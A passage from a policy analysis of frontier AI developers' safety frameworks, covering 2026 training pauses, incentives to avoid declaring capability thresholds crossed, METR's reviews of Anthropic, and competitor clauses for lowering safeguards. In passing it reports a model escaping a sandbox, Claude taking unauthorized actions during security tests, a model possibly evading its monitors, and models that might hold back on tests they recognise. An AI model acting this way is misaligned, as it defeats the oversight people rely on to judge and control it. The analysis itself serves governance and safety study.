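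Anthropic used the delay to work on alignment and on securing its model weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to such projects. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, describes another new rule, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

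No particular incident prompted Anthropic's November pause. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had reported in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its policy requires a delay at that point only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. The pause looks more like a voluntary decision than one the policy required.

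The delay to pretraining has an approximate end date, although the words "at least" allow a longer delay. The release pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That goal can serve as a condition for ending the pause only if Anthropic specifies how much security and what evidence of alignment would count as keeping up.

Amodei also said that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a more direct promise than most frameworks make, but it is hard to enforce because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. They could respond to each failure by concluding that success will just take longer.

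Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), although the company was facing growing criticism from former close allies in AI safety. The rise suggests that a short delay may cost a company less than it fears, at least when its current models are selling well. It is weak evidence of how investors would react to an indefinite pause.

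### How the pauses compare

Google DeepMind does not seem to have announced a comparable pause. In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal that it had paused advanced training, after OpenAI. Google DeepMind may have had less reason to stop, or may have slowed some work without announcing it. Its framework contains no explicit promise to halt, so the lack of an announced pause does not show that the company broke a commitment.

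| Pause | Cause | What stopped | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in; suspicion that Astra was Critical | Some reinforcement learning; Astra work that fell short of new controls; the largest planned run | Two weeks for the main training pause; longer for the largest run | Meeting new internal requirements for security and alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during security tests | Cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks, with some environments paused for longer | Review of each environment or better monitoring |
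| OpenAI, autumn | Escape from a sandbox | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | About 11 days by OpenAI's account | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, from November | A decision to raise safety standards | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for pretraining | January for pretraining; safety keeping pace with development for releases |

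Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that neither company stopped altogether during the summer pauses. The same was true in the autumn, when OpenAI's pause was broad but lasted less than two weeks and left its products on sale. Each pause that has ended was short or covered only part of the company's work, and ended when the developer judged its own safeguards adequate.

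The companies also already knew how to build most of the safeguards. Engineers can isolate a network, add a monitor or repair a faulty training environment within weeks if their employer prioritizes the work. The pauses are good evidence that frontier developers will sometimes accept delays to put safeguards in place, which many people doubted before 2026. They are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if its engineers still had no solution after six months.

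The closest thing to a missing safeguard in these cases was assurance that Astra could not evade its monitors. OpenAI lacked that assurance, and the evidence on this point was worse than it had been for the previous model. OpenAI disclosed the problem, argued that Astra was better aligned overall, and released it without waiting for a solution. That may have been a reasonable judgement about the total risk, but OpenAI did not treat the missing assurance as a reason to continue the pause.

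## Why a developer may avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed

A halt provision takes effect only after a frontier developer determines that its own model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, for example, an internal committee makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The people who decide also run the business that would have to stop. If they expect a long halt, they have a reason to want more evidence before finding that a threshold has been crossed, and the evidence is often weak enough that they can ask for more in good faith.

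### Proving that a model has crossed and proving that it has not

A few good demonstrations can prove that a model has crossed a threshold. Once Astra had combined unknown flaws to take over a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI could conclude that the model had crossed one without knowing everything else it could do.

Proving that a model has not crossed a threshold is much harder than proving that it has. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it recognised the test and held back. The developer has to rule out every explanation except lack of ability, and also allow for better tools that users may invent later.

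A developer's obligations can depend heavily on how its framework handles uncertainty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model has crossed a threshold. It can continue if the safeguards apply only once it finds a crossing, but it must act if they apply until it rules one out. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the second approach, treating a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show otherwise. OpenAI's halt provision is closer to the first, since it covers models that have reached Critical.

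Tests that are too easy make the problem worse. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the developer can no longer use them to show whether it has crossed the threshold. By February 2026, this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Outside evaluators have similar trouble. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI research capabilities are getting harder to measure.

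METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields.

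Even a unanimous survey of 16 people would leave a lot of doubt. If one in six of a company's researchers believed a model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. A larger sample would fix that, but it would not make the respondents better judges. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge the size of the effect.

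Such errors could go in either direction. *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic of an Anthropic report in which heavy users estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of more than three. The critic thought these estimates were probably inflated, but also that the report did very little to rule out a dramatic acceleration. A developer is choosing the evidence that suits it if it dismisses its staff's high estimates as exaggerated but relies on their opinion that no threshold has been crossed.

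Anthropic also tests how well models can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an unreleased system called Model 2. Model 2's score is a clear improvement, but someone still has to decide what score would count as crossing the threshold.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a halt costs a developer $1 billion a month. If the model has crossed the threshold and the developer does not declare it, accidents, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the developer $10 billion. The developer does not know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

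Declaring a crossing costs $1 billion for each month of the halt, whether or not the model is dangerous. Staying silent has an expected cost of $10 billion multiplied by the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the halt would last two months, declaring costs $2 billion, so it is cheaper than staying silent when the chance of a crossing exceeds 20 percent.

| Length of halt | Cost of declaring | Declaring pays if the chance of a crossing is above |
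|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $2 billion | 20% |
| 6 months | $6 billion | 60% |
| 9 months | $9 billion | 90% |
| 12 months | $12 billion | Never |

If the halt lasted twelve months, the developer would lose money by declaring that the model had crossed the threshold, even if the developer were certain that it had. The length of the halt depends mainly on how long the safeguards take to build, so the incentive to avoid the finding is strongest when the safeguards cannot be built, which is also when a halt would matter most.

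The example counts only the developer's own losses. If an undeclared crossing would also cost everyone else $90 billion, the total harm would be $100 billion, and a twelve-month halt would be worthwhile for society once the chance exceeded 12 percent. Above that level, the developer would still prefer not to declare a crossing, even though the public would want it to.

Real companies do not decide this way, or at least not only this way. Many people at frontier developers care about safety, and some would resign over a false finding. But the incentive can influence decisions without anyone lying. Staff can run the ambiguous test next month, choose a more favourable baseline, or ask for a second opinion. Each may be reasonable, and the model stays in use in the meantime.

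How much a halt would harm a company also depends on what it is trying to build. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's first prospectus, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and had positive cash flow for the first half of the year. At the example's rate of $1 billion a month, it could pay for a very long halt. But Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Anthropic therefore most wants its models to have the ability that would trigger its AI-research threshold.

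### How Anthropic defined its AI-research threshold

In October 2024 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Acceleration counted as dramatic if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so dramatic acceleration meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

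The February 2026 version no longer defined the threshold in terms of an entry-level researcher. It covered systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. As a working test, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed once a model could produce as much progress in one year as the field had made in two years between 2018 and 2024. This test is hard to apply to an individual model because nobody can observe the same year both with and without it. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

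Anthropic changed the definition again in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the new one. The first is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress across models. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

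The baseline has also changed. Anthropic now compares the current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The fastest period is a more demanding baseline than an average. If AI progress is running at 1.9 times the average of some earlier period, but the fastest stretch was 20 percent above that average, the current pace is only about 1.6 times that of the fastest stretch.

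Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the required increase may now be about tenfold, since ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

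This calculation is very uncertain, but it explains why an employee can honestly report working several times faster while their company is still below its threshold. It also means a company near the threshold has already changed a great deal.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products and systems. Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and still assessed the risk as low. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this assessment was less certain because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become saturated.

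The private version was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version slightly below a factor of two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

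The public wording was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but the evidence was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not. This makes it hard to accuse Anthropic of hiding a crossing, and a fairer criticism is that it told the public which side of the threshold it was on without saying how close it was.

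METR published a broader assessment the same day. Its staff had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The published part of the argument relies on a score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively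 slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

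Cotra, who works at METR but wrote independently and without seeing the redacted material, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A factor of about two makes that conclusion reasonable, but METR's comparison period is not the baseline in Anthropic's policy, so the report does not establish whether Anthropic crossed it.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its statements to investors changed quickly. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was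 met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the whole company's progress. It also makes sense to allow for expectations, because an acceleration shows up in a benchmark trend only after the research behind it is finished. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom.

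Anthropic made the finding voluntarily and earlier than a strict reading of the benchmarks required, which suggests that developers will not always avoid one. The finding also cost Anthropic fairly little, because its policy no longer requires a halt at this threshold unless the company has a significant lead. In the worked example, a finding that leads to no halt costs nothing, so a developer has no financial reason to resist it.

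### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026).

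The two companies may be in different positions. Google could have had a faster baseline, used AI differently, or had researchers who spent more of their time waiting for experiments. Its explanation for Argon is also plausible, but it shows how much the finding depends on judgement. A developer that sees unusually fast progress can attribute it to AI or to spending, and only the AI explanation points towards a threshold for automated research. METR tested the computing-power explanation at Anthropic and rejected it. A similar outside review at Google would make its finding much more informative.

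Google's own account has also become less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. This does not necessarily contradict the October finding, since AI could help a great deal without doubling the pace, but the emphasis is clearly different.

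### When developers declared early

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model needed them. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models would significantly help somebody with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and kept testing. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not get the extra protections.

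The other clear example is OpenAI's August 2026 warning that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. In both cases the developer acted on a possibility, as a cautious framework should require.

Both declarations also required relatively little sacrifice. Anthropic had spent months preparing its classifiers and security, so it could release Opus 4 on the day it applied the protections. It had also narrowed the security requirement earlier that month. In the worked example, if the halt lasts zero months, declaring is the better choice at any chance of a crossing, however small. The classifiers still need computing power and occasionally block legitimate users, but Anthropic did not have to give up a product.

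OpenAI's decision was riskier because it had no written standard for Critical safeguards and could not have known exactly how long the work would take. Still, its engineers knew how to build most of the missing controls, and it released Astra within a month. In the example, a halt of that length would justify declaring the threshold crossed once the chance exceeded roughly 10 percent.

A declaration can also benefit a company commercially, because it advertises a powerful model and makes the company look responsible. This does not mean that Anthropic or OpenAI acted cynically. But neither the cases nor Anthropic's determination of November 2026 can show how a developer would behave if it expected the halt to last for years. The available evidence fits the incentive argument but does not prove it, since a developer that had avoided a finding would be unlikely to tell anyone.

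### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator loses nothing if the developer has to stop, so it can judge the evidence more impartially. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside evaluation helps, because without that work the public would not know about the 1.97 figure or the more cautious private wording.

The value of an outside review depends on its terms, though. METR's September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto a review of its misalignment assessment, although it requested no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For the November assessment, METR controlled its own conclusions and had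 far more data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, and publishing the details might have made the race worse. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A government body could read the evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

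Evaluators also depend on developers for access, and a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back. METR accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access to models and free usage (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Reviews also take time. METR published its opinion of the July models 16 weeks after the date the report covered, when Anthropic was about to make a different determination. An evaluator would have more influence if the developer had to accept its finding, or at least had to stop until it answered the evaluator's objections.

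### A duty to act under uncertainty

A framework can also require safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that a threshold has been crossed. Delay and ambiguous tests then leave the requirement in force, which gives the developer a reason to build better tests. Adopting this rule is probably the most useful change a company could make to its own framework.

Its drawback is that saturated tests rule out very little. If a 5 percent chance of a crossing triggered a twelve-month halt, the developer in the worked example would spend $12 billion to avoid an expected loss to itself of $0.5 billion. It would be under great pressure to declare the risk ruled out, and people would then argue about what counts as ruling it out.

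A duty that increased with the likelihood of a crossing would reduce that pressure. A developer that could not rule out a crossing might have to restrict access, monitor all internal use and invite an outside reviewer. It would have to halt fully only if the probability of a crossing exceeded a stated figure. The first steps cost little enough that a company could take them often, and Anthropic took such steps with Opus 4. A full halt would still be expensive, so someone other than the developer should estimate that probability.

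### Whistleblowers and liability

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does. They can see whether managers postponed a test, ignored an awkward result or published a more confident conclusion than the internal one. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which California already provides, makes it safer to report such conduct. Whistleblowing works best when the facts are clear. If a company's researchers are evenly split over whether a model has crossed a threshold, a whistleblower can reveal the disagreement but not resolve it. Staff who own shares may also be reluctant to report a problem, because they could lose money if the company halts work on the model.

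Liability for misleading statements changes the developer's costs directly. In the worked example, suppose the prospect of lawsuits raises the cost of an undeclared crossing from $10 billion to $25 billion. A twelve-month halt, previously the more expensive choice at any probability, becomes the less expensive one when the chance of a crossing exceeds 48 percent.

Anthropic's prospectus offers a possible example. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in the document it files to sell shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $56 billion to $63 billion, so a misleading sentence about the company's rate of progress could have been very expensive. Anthropic filed three versions in 15 days, and its statements about acceleration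 became more candid with each one. The threat of lawsuits is only one possible cause, because METR's assessment came out between the second and third versions and Anthropic may have had new data.

Securities law protects investors, who may care more about a lost product than about a catastrophe, and a company that is not selling shares to the public does not have to file a prospectus. Securities law can also encourage vague warnings that almost anything may happen. A law that penalised knowingly false threshold determinations would be more direct, but it would not cover honest errors or convenient interpretations of weak evidence. It also would not shorten the halt. If the safeguards would take ten years to build, declaring that the threshold had been crossed would cost the developer in the example $120 billion, and few penalties are large enough to outweigh that.

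## Lowering the standard because competitors pose the same risk

A developer without the required safeguards may accept that its model has crossed a threshold but argue that it no longer needs those safeguards. If a rival already offers an equally dangerous model with weak protections, strong protections on one more model may prevent very little harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a version of this argument into a framework.

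### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's clause is in section 4.3 of its April 2025 framework, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on three conditions:

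- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These terms may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

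Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using any public evidence of rivals' safeguards. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard.

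Anthropic's clause for lowering its safeguards was a footnote in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic could act sooner than OpenAI, because a rival needed only to be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent measures, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, but it did not promise to stay safer than the rival. Because the footnote belonged to the rules for amending the policy, lowering the safeguards would probably have required a public amendment and board approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Version 3 replaced these rules in February 2026 with industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

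Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards are worth much less to society if only one company adopts them. For example, a thief who cannot steal Google's weights may be able to steal a similar model elsewhere. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that phrase in September, but version 3.1, from April 2026, lets the company treat the marginal risk of releasing a model as low if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. The company may also adjust its recommended security level if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

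In February 2025 Google had given a different example of when it might adjust the security level. It described widely available models with the same ability that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Their record would be some evidence that the ability was less dangerous than Google had feared, whereas weak security at another company would not be.

Meta's current framework has no explicit clause about competitors, but the definitions in its 2025 version could have had a similar effect. That version covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones, so it probably would not have covered a model that merely matched a dangerous rival. Such a model would probably also have failed the "uniquely enable" test. Meta has since broadened its definition of a frontier model and mostly dropped that test. However, when Meta studies how much a model helps people, the comparison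 group may have access to existing AI models, so a dangerous release by a rival could make Meta's next model look less harmful.

Fixed baselines avoid this problem. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, and Google's misuse thresholds are measured against a world without generative AI. A rival's release cannot change whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, though it can change what the developer has to do afterwards.

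### The case for counting only marginal risk

Suppose a developer's rival publishes the weights of a model that can coach an amateur through making a known biological weapon, so anyone can run it without safeguards. The developer has a similar model, with classifiers that stop the dangerous advice but sometimes refuse legitimate biologists. A terrorist who meets a refusal will download the rival's model instead. The classifiers prevent almost no attacks, but they still block some legitimate work.

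Restraint also puts the developer at a disadvantage. For example, it has to use computing power for monitoring, while a careless rival does not. If customers leave for that rival, the careful developer loses money for safety research and some of its influence over the industry, and the total risk might even rise.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models with public weights. It argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, so developers should save the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

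This argument is good when the dangerous help is available to everyone. A framework that made no allowance for it could require a company to guard information indefinitely, even after that information was no longer scarce. But the argument depends on attackers being able to substitute one model for another, which does not hold for many of the dangers that frameworks cover.

### Ten developers with a 1 percent risk each

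Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, perhaps because each might lose control of its own model. If nine of them operate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 percent. If the tenth operates too, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent.

Each of the ten developers can truthfully say that it adds less than one percentage point to the already high risk from the other nine. Their combined risk is nearly 1 in 10 every year, and about 63 percent over a decade. Probably none of them would accept that risk if it were the only developer.

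One company's restraint does achieve little here compared with restraint by all ten. If one developer cuts its risk to 0.1 percent, the total yearly risk falls from 9.6 to 8.7 percent, whereas it falls to 1 percent if all ten do so.

However, the tenth developer's contribution looks small only relative to the risk from the other nine. It adds about 0.91 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, almost as much as the 1 point it would add if it had no competitors. A framework that would forbid a sole developer from adding 1 point should not permit a developer to add 0.91 just because nine others pose the same risk.

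Misuse can follow a different pattern. Suppose attackers need only one badly protected model, all ten models are equally useful to them, and access to one model or all ten creates the same 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe.

| Source of the risk | Yearly risk with ten developers | If one withdraws | If all ten withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own model, independently | 9.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
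| Attackers who need any one of the models | 1% | 1% | 0% |

In the misuse case, each of the ten developers has a marginal risk of zero, so the sum is also zero even though the actual risk is 1 percent. The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest here because no company can reduce the risk alone, but if only marginal risk counts, no company is responsible for the danger either.

A developer therefore has to identify the kind of risk involved before it uses a rival's behaviour to justify a lower standard. Google's framework partly makes this distinction. It considers rivals' models when assessing protections against misuse, but does not list them as a consideration when assessing protections for models that could automate AI research. It still allows comparisons with rivals' security in both cases.

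OpenAI's clause covers all three of its categories, including AI self-improvement, and applies to Critical models as well as High ones. This is hard to justify for safeguards against misalignment, because a competitor's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's own model any less likely to sabotage its training. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase should rule out most uses of the clause to weaken these safeguards, but only if OpenAI applies it to absolute increases in risk, like the 0.91 points above.

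### Checking what the rival has done

OpenAI has not specified how it would confirm that a rival lacked comparable safeguards. For a public product, OpenAI could buy access and measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests. It could also test published weights directly. Such tests would not reveal how well the rival monitors its users or protects its weights, and companies keep most of that information private.

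A rival that publishes little about its security may look careless when it is only secretive. The developer making the comparison also benefits from judging the rival careless, because it can then lower its own costs. It would be safer to treat the rival's security as unknown when evidence is missing and to ask an outside reviewer to make the comparison, but the clause requires neither. The chief executive, who has the final say on safety decisions, could presumably invoke the clause against the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

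A rival's unreleased models are even harder to assess. OpenAI's clause can apply when a rival has developed but not released a dangerous model, and Anthropic's could apply before the rival had crossed the threshold. A developer would then be relaxing its current safeguards because of a model that it could not test or that did not yet exist.

Even accurate information about the rival's safeguards would not show that the two models are equally dangerous. High and Critical are broad categories, so two models can share a rating while one is much more reliable, cheaper or better at the hardest steps. Models that differ only slightly on ordinary benchmarks can also differ greatly in practice. The existence of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the UK government's hardest hacking test, would not show that releasing Astra without safeguards added little risk.

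An estimate of marginal risk is mostly a guess unless it measures what attackers could do with the rival's model alone, and then what they could do with both models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

A second model can add risk even when it is no more capable than the first, because attackers can try to get past either model's safeguards. If each model's safeguards have an independent 10 percent chance of failing against a particular attacker, that attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting help from one model and a 19 percent chance of getting it from at least one of two. The claim that another release adds almost no risk is therefore most convincing when the first model has almost no working safeguards left.

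### Whether the conditions prevent a race

Requiring a developer to acknowledge publicly that it has lowered its standard is useful because staff, customers and governments learn of the change, and the rival can contest what the developer says about it. A company may also hesitate to make such an announcement just before a major release. But acknowledgement does not make the model safer, and it may become routine once several companies have done it. Detailed evidence about a rival's weak safeguards could also show attackers which model to use, so some of it should go to a government or outside reviewer instead of the public.

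Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk had the advantage of requiring it to discuss the danger that all the models create together, which a statement that "our model adds little" leaves out. Its promise to press for regulation also addressed the reason it was lowering its safeguards. But Anthropic could have kept both promises while its safeguards only matched those of the least careful developer, or were worse.

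OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards score 100 on some scale and a careless rival's score 40, OpenAI can lower its own but must stay above 40. If the rival later improves to 60, OpenAI must stay above 60. This rule prevents two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, provided both follow it and measure each other's safeguards accurately.

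The rule fails if developers underestimate each other's protections. Suppose two developers start with protections rated 100, and each underestimates the other's by 10 percent because it cannot see all of them. Each treats the apparent gap as sufficient reason to use the clause. One believes its rival is at 90, so it lowers its own to 91. The rival estimates that as 82 and moves to 83. The next two moves take them to about 76 and 69. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful one, and each can cite the other's latest reduction as a reason for its own.

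Safeguards can't be ranked on a single scale. A company might have better classifiers than its rival but worse weight security, and still describe its safeguards as more protective overall. A promise to have more protective safeguards than competitors would mean more if it applied separately to theft, misuse and misalignment.

More importantly, a developer can be safer than a careless rival and still not be safe enough. If a model needs a score of 90 to keep the risk acceptable, 41 is inadequate whatever the rival does. OpenAI's other condition, that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk, does not solve this because it limits only the increase, not the total. Several developers could each judge their own increase acceptable, as in the ten-developer example.

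A limit on total risk would at least make the problem visible. With a limit of 2 percent a year, two of the ten developers would stay just under it at a combined 1.99 percent, and a third would exceed it by raising the total to 2.97 percent. After that, nobody could use the clause without admitting that the industry had exceeded the limit. But one company observing the limit would not bring the others below it, which is also the main objection to pausing alone.

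### When nobody can build the safeguard

A careful developer can still use a safeguard that a rival has declined to use. The situation is worse when nobody has the safeguard, because every developer that continues past the threshold does so without it and gives the others a reason to follow.

Suppose a careful developer reaches a threshold in January that requires protection against the most capable states, which is SL5 on RAND's scale. It cannot provide that protection, so it stops. The least careful of its capable competitors is five months behind and has SL2 security. In June, that competitor trains a comparable model and keeps going. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the careful developer can now argue that its own model adds little risk and resume with security slightly better than SL2. Under a clause like Anthropic's, it might have resumed in the spring, once the competitor was clearly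 on track to catch up.

The pause has lasted about five months, a length unrelated to how long SL5 takes to build, and the careful developer still lacks the safeguard it lacked in January. A third company can now cite either of the other two, and a new competitor with even weaker security would lower the standard again. The standard therefore tends towards that of the least careful developer able to build such a model, although OpenAI's version would keep the company slightly above it.

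Developers do not have to use these clauses, and concern about their reputation, their staff or lawsuits may keep their standards higher. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, for instance, it announced stronger safeguards instead of citing a rival's weaker ones. But in that case OpenAI could build most of the safeguards it thought it needed. Developers are much more tempted to use the clause when the alternative is a pause with no foreseeable end.

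A company's framework cannot remove the underlying problem, because it does not bind the competitor whose low standard the others cite. Google emphasises that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must adopt its SL4 recommendation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government interventions that "shift incentives" and help with monitoring and coordination. If a minimum standard applied to every capable developer and inspections checked compliance, no company could use a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its own.

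## Changing the framework when its safeguards cannot be promised

A competitor clause lets a developer relax some of its safeguards because of what a rival has done. A developer that doubts it could ever meet its own standard alone can change the framework instead. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August.

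### Who can change a framework

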